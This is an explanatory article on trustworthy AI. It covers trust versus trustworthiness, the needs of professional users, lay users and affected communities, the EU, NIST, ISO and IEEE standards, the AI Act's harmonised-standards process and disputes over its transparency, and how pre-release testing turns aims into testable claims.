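# Standards and best practices for trustworthy AI: validating systems for professionals, lay users and affected communities

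## What trustworthy means, and to whom

Governments, standards bodies and companies use the term "trustworthy AI" for artificial intelligence systems that deserve people's confidence. The term also refers to a policy programme, a growing body of principles, standards and tests through which developers should show that their systems deserve that confidence. The programme took shape in 2019. In April an expert group advising the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and in May the member governments of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles with the same aim. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in January 2023 with a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

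According to RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from Britain's academic network for responsible AI, the European, OECD and British texts emphasise similar core values, including transparency, fairness, accountability, privacy and human oversight. But no definition of trustworthiness is universally accepted, and organisations that endorse the principles still struggle to apply them in daily practice, particularly in regulated fields such as healthcare and law.

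### A definition with two gaps

The closest thing to a common definition comes from ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies. Their 2022 vocabulary, ISO/IEC TS 5723, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The same wording had already appeared in their *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), a technical report that sets no requirements. The definition doesn't specify whose expectations count or who must be able to verify that they are met.

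ISO/IEC defines a stakeholder as anyone who can affect a decision or activity, can be affected by it, or believes that it affects them. That includes nearly everyone, and their expectations conflict. A hospital may expect triage software to shorten the queue, while a patient expects it never to miss a heart attack. If the developer lowers the threshold for calling a case urgent, the software misses fewer heart attacks but the urgent queue grows. The definition of trustworthiness does not rank the two expectations. A note to it lists characteristics that may matter, including reliability, security, privacy, safety, accountability and usability, but which ones apply depends on the context. The 2020 report also excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope, so it sets no pass mark.

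The word "verifiable" raises a similar difficulty, because engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification confirms that a system meets its written specification. Validation confirms that it does what its intended use requires in the setting where people will use it. Triage software might pass verification because it returns a score within two seconds and matches the urgency category in nine out of ten old hospital records, as its specification requires. Those records cannot show whether a tired nurse who consults the software at night will send the right patient through first, so validation has to test that.

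Both checks require data, access and expertise that most stakeholders lack, so they have to rely on someone else to verify the system. ISO/IEC acknowledge that for people without a technical background, trust may depend less on objective verification of a system's performance than on an explanation of its observed behaviour.

### One tool, three audiences

In an invented example, a regional health authority buys a single triage tool, a program that takes in symptoms and medical records and returns an urgency score. Nurses in the emergency department consult it, and patients use it at home through a phone app. The authority also uses the scores to rank residents for follow-up calls and home visits, without telling them. Researchers have attempted something close to the first use. RAi UK describes DAISY, a prototype for robot-assisted emergency triage that the universities of York and Southampton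 worked on with a hospital trust, hoping to cut waiting times and doctors' workload.

The nurse is a professional user, a person with training in the task who uses the system at work and is accountable for the result. She can compare the score with the patient in front of her, and she sees hundreds of scores over some months. But she seldom learns what happened to the people she sent home, so her experience is incomplete. A bad decision could damage her professional standing and do even greater harm to her patient. She is formally allowed to override any single score, but doing so gets harder on a crowded shift or under a manager who counts overrides. She usually can't refuse to use the tool altogether.

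The patient at home is a lay user, someone who uses the system without training in the task. He sees what the app tells him and knows his own symptoms. He can do little to tell good advice from bad, because he has only one or two cases to judge by and lacks the knowledge that would make the app unnecessary. If the app wrongly reassures him, his health may suffer. If it wrongly alarms him, he may spend a needless night in a waiting room. He can stop using the app and ring a doctor if one is available.

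The resident on the ranked list belongs to an affected community, meaning the people whose lives the system's outputs change, whether or not they use it or know of it. At most, she notices that nobody called, and she cannot refuse a ranking she has never heard of. She could lose her place in the queue for care, and if the scores are less accurate for her neighbourhood or age group, others in that group could lose theirs too.

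Validation always refers to an intended use, so evidence that the tool helps nurses does not validate it for the other two uses. The nurse can correct a wrong score before it does harm, but the patient alone with his phone has nobody to correct it for him, and an error in the resident's case may never be discovered.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most research on trust in machines takes its vocabulary from the study of workplaces. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be "vulnerable to the actions of another party", on the expectation that the other party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. In the case of AI, the other party is a system or its maker, and the person trusting it expects it to do well.

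Trustworthiness, unlike trust, consists of the properties of a system and its makers that would justify trust, whether or not anyone perceives them. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's own judgement of how trustworthy a system is. Mayer and colleagues modelled this judgement and sorted the grounds of trust into three. Ability is competence within a particular domain. Benevolence is the other party's wish to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Each can vary without the others. In their example, a junior employee might not confide a mistake to a would-be mentor who is highly able and known for integrity but has no attachment to the junior. Predictability is not enough either. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but people don't bring him bad news. Similarly,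 a triage tool that put one district last every time would be consistent without giving anybody there a reason to trust it.

The three grounds for trust do not apply equally well to machines. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on people working with automated equipment, matches them with performance (what the automation does), process (how its algorithms work) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended). Ability corresponds well to performance. Benevolence applies poorly because a program has no attachment to a patient, which leaves only the intentions of the people who made it and those who put it to use. In the triage case those intentions may differ, for example if the developer meant the score to help nurses and the health authority is using it to ration visits.

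Reliance is acting on a system's output, and it can happen with or without trust. Mayer and colleagues observed that an employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any betrayal. A nurse may likewise follow the score because hospital policy tells her to. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and note that workload, time pressure and confidence in one's own skill affect whether trust leads to reliance. A log of how often nurses accept the score therefore measures reliance, while a questionnaire about their confidence in it measures something closer to trust or perceived trustworthiness, and neither shows whether the tool works well.

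Overreliance is following a system when it is wrong, and underreliance is ignoring it when it is right. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit. Lee and See propose calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how trustworthy the system is on the task in hand. Such trust should also be fine-grained enough to reflect differences in capability, and specific to the function and the moment. A nurse with calibrated trust might rely on the tool for chest pain but give it less weight for small children.

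Lee and See's advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust". They also suggested that a simpler, less capable system that people understand may serve them better than a more capable one they don't, because the joint performance of person and system depends on the person knowing when to rely on it. Calibrating trust does not simply mean making people more suspicious. In one experiment they cite, people who scored high on complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, against 18.7% for the comparison group. This is a single surprising result under one experimental condition, and Lee and See suggest only tentatively that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust.

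Because soundness and the perception of soundness can come apart, four situations are possible.

| | People judge the tool sound | People judge the tool unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **The tool is sound** | Nurses and patients follow good advice | Underreliance: they ignore correct warnings and the benefit goes to waste |
| **The tool is unsound** | Overreliance: they follow wrong scores | Nurses and patients protect themselves; residents on the ranked list still bear the errors |

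A reassuring interface or a publicity campaign can move people from the right-hand column to the left in either row, but in the lower row this does harm. Only improving the tool itself moves people from the lower row to the upper. In the last cell, distrust protects people who can act on it, but the residents cannot, because the health authority decides whether to rely on the score.

People can trust a trustworthy system for the wrong reasons. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. If a patient trusts a sound triage app because the logo looks medical, his trust is unwarranted, since he would have trusted a broken app with the same logo. This suggests testing whether trust falls when the system is made worse. If it doesn't, the trust was based on something other than trustworthiness. The paper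 also ties trust to a contract, meaning a particular thing the person expects the system to do, so "do you trust this tool?" has no clear answer until somebody specifies what the tool is trusted to do.

### Judging from cues

People cannot perceive a system's trustworthiness directly. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) draw on psychological research into how people judge each other's personalities and propose that users judge systems in the same way, from cues. A cue is any evidence that a person takes as a sign of quality, such as an accuracy figure in the manual, an odd output, a colleague's remark or the look of the screen.

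An accurate judgement needs four things. First, the cue has to be relevant to the quality being judged. A human-sounding voice often raises trust, but a developer can give one to any system, good or bad. Second, the cue has to be available, and patients rarely have access to facts about the training data. Third, the person has to detect it, which is unlikely if the error rates are behind a faint link at the bottom of a page. Fourth, the person has to give it the right weight. Schlicker and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which lay people let a handful of personal experiences outweigh the results of large-scale testing, and to a tendency for errors early in use to count more heavily than later ones. A failure at any of these steps makes the judgement less accurate, so publishing more information prevents only some of the ways people misjudge a system.

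People also judge against different standards, and a system can meet the same standard for one person but not another. In a made-up example, two people both require a skin-cancer detector to be 90% accurate, and it reaches 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin. It is trustworthy for the person with light skin and not for the person with dark skin. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that a system has as many actual trustworthinesses as there are people assessing it. This is a sensible way to settle whose expectations count, but it has the uncomfortable consequence, which they accept, that a system becomes more trustworthy when a person lowers their standards. They have in mind people who expect near-perfection from machines. A patient with no doctor within reach might lower his standards too, and it would be strange to say the app had improved. It is safer to separate the facts about the system,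 which do not depend on the observer, from the level of performance each audience needs, which somebody has to set and defend.

Much of the evidence reaches people second-hand. A developer tests the system and writes a summary, a certifier reads the summary and issues a label, a hospital manager sees the label and buys the product, and a nurse hears the manager's endorsement. At each step, someone passes on a judgement shaped by their own standards, and information is lost. If the developer reports only overall accuracy, the certifier may never learn what kinds of errors the system makes. Some second-hand cues are fraudulent, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Schlicker and colleagues mention. They also distinguish accurate judgements from justified ones. Suppose a patient weighed every available cue sensibly, but the app still misled him because nothing on the screen showed that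 it performed poorly for his condition. His judgement was inaccurate but justified. Saying that he lacked "calibrated trust" would blame him for the maker's failure to supply that cue.

The model is a theory, and its support so far is mostly qualitative. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues held 51 interviews with 65 people who had interacted with a "virtual doctor" built on a language model, much like the patient with the triage app. Participants' trust ranged from none to complete, and many trusted the system only under certain conditions. They differed in their benchmarks, in their own theories of how such systems work and in the cues they looked for. The involvement of third parties in development and testing also mattered considerably to their judgements. Such interviews can show why people disagree about the same system, but they do not establish who is right.

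### Can a machine be trusted at all?

Some philosophers think that the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the European expert group, wrote in a 2019 newspaper article that only human beings can be trustworthy, and he dismissed trustworthy AI as a marketing story. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) develops this objection. Some accounts define trust as counting on someone's goodwill, and others define it as holding them to a duty and blaming them if they break it. Ryan argues that a program has no goodwill and that blaming it is pointless, so we can only predict its behaviour from its record, which he calls reliance. An older definition of trust, by Mayer and colleagues, gives him some support because it is limited to a party "who is perceived to act and react with volition".

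Ryan asks whether it makes sense to take a trusting attitude towards machines. The word "perceived" offers only an indirect reply. People do respond socially to computers, as Lee and See stress, but this explains why they take that attitude, not whether it makes sense. Braun and Albrecht answer Ryan more directly in *The Necessity and Possibility of Trustworthy AI*. In their view, relying on AI is risky in the same characteristic way as relying on another human agent, so the concept of trust properly applies to AI.

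Another reply accepts the objection but holds that people trust the developers, the hospital and the regulator rather than the system itself, which is trustworthy only in a derived sense. *Conceptualizing Trustworthiness and Trust* (2024), a paper about 6G mobile networks, similarly argues that a technical system can be trustworthy in a human sense only if engineers make it so, and that people will continue to delegate their trust to organisations that vouch for products.

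Placing trust in the people behind the system rather than in the system itself works well for the resident on the ranked list, who deals only with a health authority that owes her reasons and a remedy. It helps the nurse less, because she may think highly of the developer and still has to decide whether this score is right for this patient. Whichever side is right in the philosophical dispute, tests of the system cannot cover everything that would justify trust, because part of that depends on how its makers and overseers behave. The tests are still necessary, however good an opinion the nurse has of those people.

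The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018) and earlier lectures that "more trust" is the wrong goal, because trust is valuable only when people place it in those who deserve it. She says institutions should aim to be trustworthy and give the public usable evidence of their competence, honesty and reliability. This applies Lee and See's advice for designers to public life, and it is harder to do than persuading people to trust an institution.

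### How researchers use the word

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether research at two leading AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, distinguishes between these notions. They found 241 papers from 2018 to 2025 that contained the word "trustworthiness", and kept the 43 that contributed to understanding it.

The definitions fell into seven groups. Six centred, respectively, on transparency; audits and compliance; the human-like features of systems; ethics and fairness; regulation and harm to society; and technical robustness. The seventh adopted existing models, chiefly those of Mayer and of Lee and See, or the NIST and ISO definitions. Of the characteristics listed by ISO, transparency came up in 21 papers, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and safety and reliability in three each. A patient with chest pain would rank these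 in nearly the reverse order. The choice of venues may partly explain the ranking, since the review left out the big technical conferences, where robustness would probably rank higher. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that limit and the predominance of Western institutions at both meetings.

The papers also differed in whose trust they studied, with 20 covering users of a particular system, 12 citizens and only two practitioners.

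Mehrotra and colleagues are blunter about measurement in their review, describing a "problematic conflation" of trust, which is a state of mind, with trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Some papers used agree-or-disagree scales, some counted how often participants followed the AI's answer, and some computed technical scores, with little theory to connect the results. Thirty-four of the 43 papers had no explicit verification or validation. The most common method among the other nine was a survey, used in five. A survey can help establish what people think of a system, but it cannot confirm that the system meets its specification or works where people use it.

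Mehrotra and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the fact that the papers mostly don't address who gets to set the criteria. They also doubt that commercial suppliers will volunteer cues that make a product look mediocre, since doing so costs sales. They propose that designers explain why they chose particular attributes and metrics, how they weighted them, and whose point of view those decisions reflect.

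## What the standards ask developers to show

Mehrotra and colleagues found that researchers rarely discuss who gets to set the criteria for trustworthy AI. Governments and standards bodies have been setting them since 2019, in documents that vary widely in how binding they are. Ethical guidelines and voluntary frameworks are advisory. In a technical standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation, and a developer can claim to meet the standard only by satisfying every requirement that applies. A law can attach legal consequences to meeting a standard, as European Union law now does.

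### Two lists of seven

The 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* set out seven requirements, and NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The two lists correspond roughly as follows.

| EU expert group (2019) | NIST framework (2023) |
|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced |
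| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Human agency and oversight | No separate characteristic |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No separate characteristic |

The main difference in scope is in the two bottom rows. The expert group wanted people to be able to intervene in a system's decisions, monitor its operation and decide whether to use it. It also wanted developers to consider effects on the environment and on democracy. NIST includes human oversight and environmental impact among the tasks its framework suggests to organisations, but it doesn't count either as a characteristic of a trustworthy system.

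The lists also differ in emphasis. The expert group put accuracy, reliability, fallback plans and resistance to attack under a single heading. NIST divides them among three and treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics. On that view, a triage tool that can't recognise a heart attack has failed, even if it protects privacy and explains its outputs clearly.

Items within each list conflict. Suppose the triage tool explains a score by showing the nurse the five most similar past patients. She can easily follow that explanation, but it may expose those patients' records. If the developer makes the records less precise to protect privacy, the explanation becomes vaguer, and the scores may become less accurate for small groups, which have few records. Fairness and privacy also conflict, because comparing error rates across ethnic groups requires knowing patients'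 ethnicity.

NIST acknowledges several of these conflicts, including interpretability against privacy and accuracy against interpretability, and says that how to resolve them depends on the context and the values at stake. It also lets organisations decide how much risk to tolerate. The expert group was stricter, asking developers to identify trade-offs, document their reasons, and not proceed with a system in its existing form if they could find no ethically acceptable trade-off. Neither body set a threshold, so two developers could follow the same document conscientiously, and one might release a precise tool that nobody can interpret while the other released a simple one that misses more cases.

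### What each audience gets

Both documents serve professional users fairly well. NIST suggests that organisations define how proficient operators need to be with a system and assess whether they meet that standard. The expert group wanted explanations suited to the recipient's expertise, and gave laypeople, regulators and researchers as examples. For lay users, it asked mainly that they know when they are dealing with an AI system and what it can and cannot do. This is useful to the patient with the triage app, but a list of limitations won't help him much if he cannot tell whether any of them apply to his case.

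The commitments to affected communities are weaker. The expert group encouraged developers to consult people whom a system may affect and called for accessible redress when things go wrong. NIST suggests that organisations consult affected communities "as necessary", given the organisation's own risk tolerance, so the organisation decides whether consultation is necessary. NIST also suggests that organisations set up ways for those communities to report problems and appeal outcomes. But people can appeal a decision only if they know about it, and the resident on the health authority's ranked list does not.

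The engineers' association IEEE goes furthest in separating audiences. Its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001-2021, covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and expert advisers in legal disputes. For each group, it defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5. A system can have different levels for different groups. A buyer can specify the levels before development starts, or an assessor can score a finished system.

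For users, level 1 means accessible information about how the system works and how it should behave in typical situations. Level 2 adds interactive training in which people can practise using the system. At level 3 a user can ask the system why it just did something, and at level 4 what it would do in a given situation. At level 5 the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user. For bystanders, the lower levels cover more basic matters, such as whether people can tell that a machine is autonomous and what data it collects about them.

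This is more exact than a general demand for transparency. A hospital could require level 4 for its nurses and also require that investigators be able to reconstruct what the tool did on a particular night. But nurses and patients both count as users, and an explanation that satisfies a nurse may baffle a patient. An assessor can confirm that a "why" function exists without learning whether anybody understands its answers. The idea of a bystander also fits a delivery robot on the pavement better than an office ranking program that the resident never encounters. Because the standard covers only transparency, a tool could reach level 5 for every group and still give bad advice.

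### A well-run organisation and a sound product

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international AI standard, was published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines it uses to direct its AI work. Managers must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, consider how their systems affect individuals and societies, run internal audits and correct problems. An annex lists controls, including documentation for users and a way for outsiders to report harm, and the organisation must justify any it omits. An independent certifier can audit these arrangements and issue a certificate. Whether certification improves companies' behaviour or increases people's trust in them is a separate empirical question.

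A standard for a product's measured properties would instead name a property, a test and a way to judge the result. For the triage tool, it might require the developer to measure the share of heart attacks the tool misses, using records from hospitals that supplied no training data, and to report the figure separately for women and men. It might also set a maximum.

Meeting ISO/IEC 42001 does not establish that a product would pass such a test. A developer might find during its risk assessment that the tool misses more heart attacks in women, decide that this is a risk it is willing to accept, record the decision and review it every year. A good auditor might challenge that decision, but the standard sets no maximum miss rate. The management system could therefore meet the standard while the tool remained less safe for women. A disorganised start-up might also build an accurate tool but fail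 to qualify for a certificate.

Process standards can require an organisation to keep testing its system, which a product test cannot. A test result describes one version of a system on one set of cases, and it becomes outdated when the developer retrains the model or a hospital's patients change. The organisation will notice only if it keeps testing. A standard that covers every sector must also, in practice, apply to the organisation, because no single error rate could suit medical triage, exam marking and credit scoring.

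The difference has legal consequences under the EU's AI Act, the 2024 law that places duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring as examples, and the Act also lists emergency patient triage. Article 17 requires these providers to run a quality management system that includes procedures for testing and validation. The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for meeting this duty, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and the purpose of each management system.

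This ruling reflects two definitions of risk. International management standards define it as the effect of uncertainty, in practice usually on an organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. A developer's possible loss of a hospital contract is therefore a risk in the ISO sense, while the Act's definition covers harm to a patient whom the tool wrongly sends home. The two approaches overlap because ISO/IEC 42001 includes an assessment of effects on individuals, but the European Commission requested a new standard focused on compliance with the Act.

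The result is EN 18286:2026, whose requirements also fall on the organisation. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* describes them as covering "a quality management system for organizations that provide AI systems", in any sector. The standard gives providers a clearer way to organise and document their work, but it cannot show that a particular triage tool is accurate enough for a particular emergency department. CEN and CENELEC, which wrote the standard, therefore overstate its effect when they say in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it "changes everything".

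The Commission's checklist for reviewing AI standards favours product standards. It calls for requirements clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices, tests that others can reproduce, and requirements on the design and properties of products rather than on a company's competence or resources. A quality management standard does not easily meet the last criterion, because Article 17 itself imposes a duty on the organisation. The measurable requirements will have to come from standards on matters such as accuracy and robustness.

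### From a request to a legal presumption

Since 1985, EU product legislation has generally set only "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. Companies can usually prove compliance another way, but following a harmonised standard gives them greater legal certainty. For the AI Act, the process starts with a formal request from the Commission to CEN and CENELEC, two private European organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. The Commission issued its first request in 2023, before the Act became law, and replaced it with an amended one in 2025.

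The request covers ten areas:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record keeping through logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after sale
- conformity assessment, the procedure for establishing that a system or organisation meets the requirements

Much of the expert group's list appears here in more technical form, but societal and environmental well-being and fairness have no areas of their own. Fairness is addressed partly through the quality of datasets, and the committee is also drafting a standard on bias.

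JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies. According to the European Commission, seven of its officials are registered as observers, who explain the law and point out problems but don't vote or draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in progress and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

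Once the committee finishes a draft, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which any interested party can comment through a national body. Their members then normally hold a formal vote. Next, the Commission checks whether the standard matches the request and guarantees the level of protection that the Act requires. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that maps each clause to the legal requirement it addresses.

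Citation turns the document into a harmonised standard with legal effect. A provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, and public authorities that disagree must show that the provider does not comply. The presumption extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, so a company that meets EN 18286 gains no presumption for accuracy or cybersecurity. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object, after which the Commission may keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

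These standards mainly cover the duties of providers. Under the Act, information for "users" chiefly means instructions for organisations that deploy a system, such as the hospital. Nurses therefore get it through their employer, and a patient at home may not get it. The resident on the ranked list depends on other parts of the Act, which require organisations to tell people when certain high-risk systems help to make decisions about them. Those parts also give some people a right to an explanation. The health authority could therefore fail to inform her even if the developer met every harmonised standard.

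### Standards behind schedule

EN 18286 is the first AI Act standard to complete the route to legal effect. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to their *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and announced its publication the following month. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that it took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published its citation.

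Most of the other standards were still unfinished in July 2026. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a status list from Luxembourg, shows the risk management standard, prEN 18228, as under development. Also unfinished were the three parts of the "AI trustworthiness framework", prEN 18229, on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the drafts on cybersecurity, bias, datasets, conformity assessment and the accuracy of computer vision systems. The list includes five major documents that JTC 21 had already published. Three are technical reports, and the other two are standards that cover quality management (EN 18286) and the competence of professional AI ethicists rather than how to measure an AI system.

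At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to speed up work on the standards, hoping to have them ready by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the drafts for information and final comments. If the result of the public enquiry was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and leave any comments from the enquiry for the next version.

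That last measure disadvantages outsiders, because the enquiry is their main chance to influence a text they have not helped to write. Under the faster procedure, a patients' group could point out a real flaw, and the Commission might still cite the flawed version while the committee worked on its successor. CEN and CENELEC say the enquiry keeps the process open, and they plan to begin the revision immediately after publication.

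EU legislators have postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, amended the Act. The Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dates its entry into force to 27 July. Duties for the high-risk uses that the Act lists by name now start in December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI built into products already under EU safety law start in August 2028 instead of August 2027. The Parliament and Council attributed the heavier than expected burden on companies partly to late standards and partly to delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. The postponement spares providers from having to prove compliance without the expected standards, but people subject to high-risk systems must wait longer for the protections.

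### NIST's zero drafts

The United States has no equivalent of the European presumption for AI, and its AI standards are voluntary. Private organisations write them by consensus among interested experts, which can take years. NIST reports that contributors to its work on AI standards keep raising two needs that are hard to meet together: producing standards quickly and getting contributions from many people who don't normally take part in standardisation.

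In a pilot project, NIST is doing much of the consultation before a standards organisation starts work. It proposes topics and asks the public which to prioritise. For each selected topic, it publishes a concept paper, collects comments, releases an initial draft and revises it through further rounds. It then submits the result, a "zero draft", to a standards organisation as a proposal. People who can't attend years of committee meetings can influence the text by email, and NIST also invites organisations to host listening sessions. But the standards organisation can rewrite or reject the draft, so people's input may not reach the final standard.

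The pilot has two topics, public documentation and the testing of AI systems. In July 2026 NIST released the first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, and took comments until 16 September, ahead of a revision that may be final. The draft lists the fields that documentation of a model or dataset should or could include. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) explains that the templates should make such documents consistent and comparable, and that they give a starting point to organisations without the resources to design their own. ANSI, which coordinates American voluntary standards, also reports NIST's view that standard documentation could strengthen trust in models and datasets.

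Comparable documentation would help professional buyers. A hospital choosing between two triage tools could look for the same facts in the same place and notice when one supplier had left a field blank. A lay user is less likely to read the document at all. Documentation of the model does not address the resident's problem, which is how the health authority uses the scores. A poor system can also have complete and accurate documentation, so documentation helps only if someone has the knowledge to read it and the power to reject the product.

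### Who writes the standards

Who gets to participate is a more pressing question in the European system because its private committees write texts with legal effect. Some technical choices are also choices about rights. For example, a committee that decides how large a gap in error rates is acceptable between two ethnic groups is deciding a question about discrimination, even if the clause appears to be only about measurement.

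In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It argued that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public can't see who takes part. It asked the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations. It also called for public access to minutes and working documents, and for consultants to disclose their clients, since a consultant may sit on a committee under one organisation's name while working for someone else.

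The group had already put similar concerns to the Commission, which replied in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that transparency is a key principle of standardisation organisations and part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct. But the code also bars participants from revealing other people's identity or affiliation without prior consent when they use information from meetings that isn't in the official minutes. Working documents stay within the participating bodies. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) coordinates the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) to keep the public informed about the work, but the newsletter has to refer readers to their national standards bodies for details because ongoing projects are confidential.

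In its reply to the Ombudsman of 12 February 2026, the European Commission defended industry's role in turning legal requirements into technical specifications. It argued that this work takes specialist knowledge and that private companies are the main users of the results. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because those rules would exclude the companies that build AI systems. This is a good argument for letting developers take part, since they often know best how their systems fail, but a weak one for withholding their names, because a company can contribute its expertise just as well under its own name.

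The evidence on how much influence industry has in JTC 21 is poor. The Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the committee's experts. If that is right, the complaint overstates how far companies outnumber everyone else. But the Commission holds no official statistics, the members' list does not show professional affiliations, and the questionnaire results are on a platform closed to outsiders. The "independents" might also include some of the consultants whose clients the campaigners want to know about. A count of experts also does not measure influence, which depends partly on who has time to draft text and attend every meeting.

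Some public-interest groups have a substantial role. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The trade union confederation chairs the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps to fund this through operating grants, which cover all standardisation work, not just AI, and average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the unions. Yet the Commission accepts that the length of the process, the cost of taking part and a shortage of standardisation skills still hold such groups back. The small drafting group of October 2025 drew its members from experts who were already active, which probably favours organisations that could afford to take part from the start.

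Reading the texts can also cost money. The German standards body DIN (2026) listed the draft of EN 18286 from €149.80 while it was open for comment. A software company can easily afford that, but the price may deter a small patients' association that wants to know whether the draft concerns it. The Greek standards body, by contrast, put the text of the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), online.

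The legal dispute is over when a standard becomes law. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest required the disclosure of harmonised standards, since they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts this for standards it has cited, but argues that drafts, agendas and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was less sure. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the court had taken no position on documents from the drafting process. This matters because the public gains a right to see the finished standard only after the most useful time to object has passed.

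Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her finding of no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it was working to involve civil society more. But she made several suggestions on transparency and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to open up the procedures. Her office publicised that request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, and CEN and CENELEC are private bodies outside her remit, so any change depends on how hard the Commission is willing to press the two bodies.

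## Testing the system before release

The standards published so far largely leave providers to decide what to test. Developers cannot test trustworthiness directly, so they have to test specific claims, such as that a triage tool gives an urgent score to at least 99 in 100 adults who arrive at a particular emergency department with a heart attack. Much of the work of testing is choosing these claims and recording which aspects of trustworthiness they leave out.

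### From an aim to a testable claim

NIST calls this work TEVV (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). In NIST's *Outline* (2025), the plan for a future standard on TEVV, evaluation is the broadest of the four terms and covers any documented way of determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification is evaluation against the specification, and validation is evaluation against the intended use. Testing is a method of evaluation that uses a strictly specified, repeatable procedure to measure a defined characteristic. Interviews with nurses can therefore be part of an evaluation without being a test.

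Validation requires knowledge of the setting and the user, which a developer that sells to fifty hospitals may not have. Each hospital knows its own setting but cannot inspect the model. NIST describes this split in knowledge as a common problem in AI supply chains. A developer can verify a triage tool alone but needs each hospital's help to validate it.

Under the outline, an organisation starts with an objective, derives requirements from it, turns those into measurable criteria and then chooses its methods. If the objective is a tool that is safe for patients with chest pain, one requirement is that it must not give a low score to somebody who is having a heart attack. To make that measurable, the developer has to define which scores count as low and who counts as having had a heart attack. If only patients with a hospital diagnosis count, the test leaves out people whom a doctor sent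 home and who collapsed three days later. The tool may have made the same mistake as the doctor in those cases, so leaving them out makes it look better.

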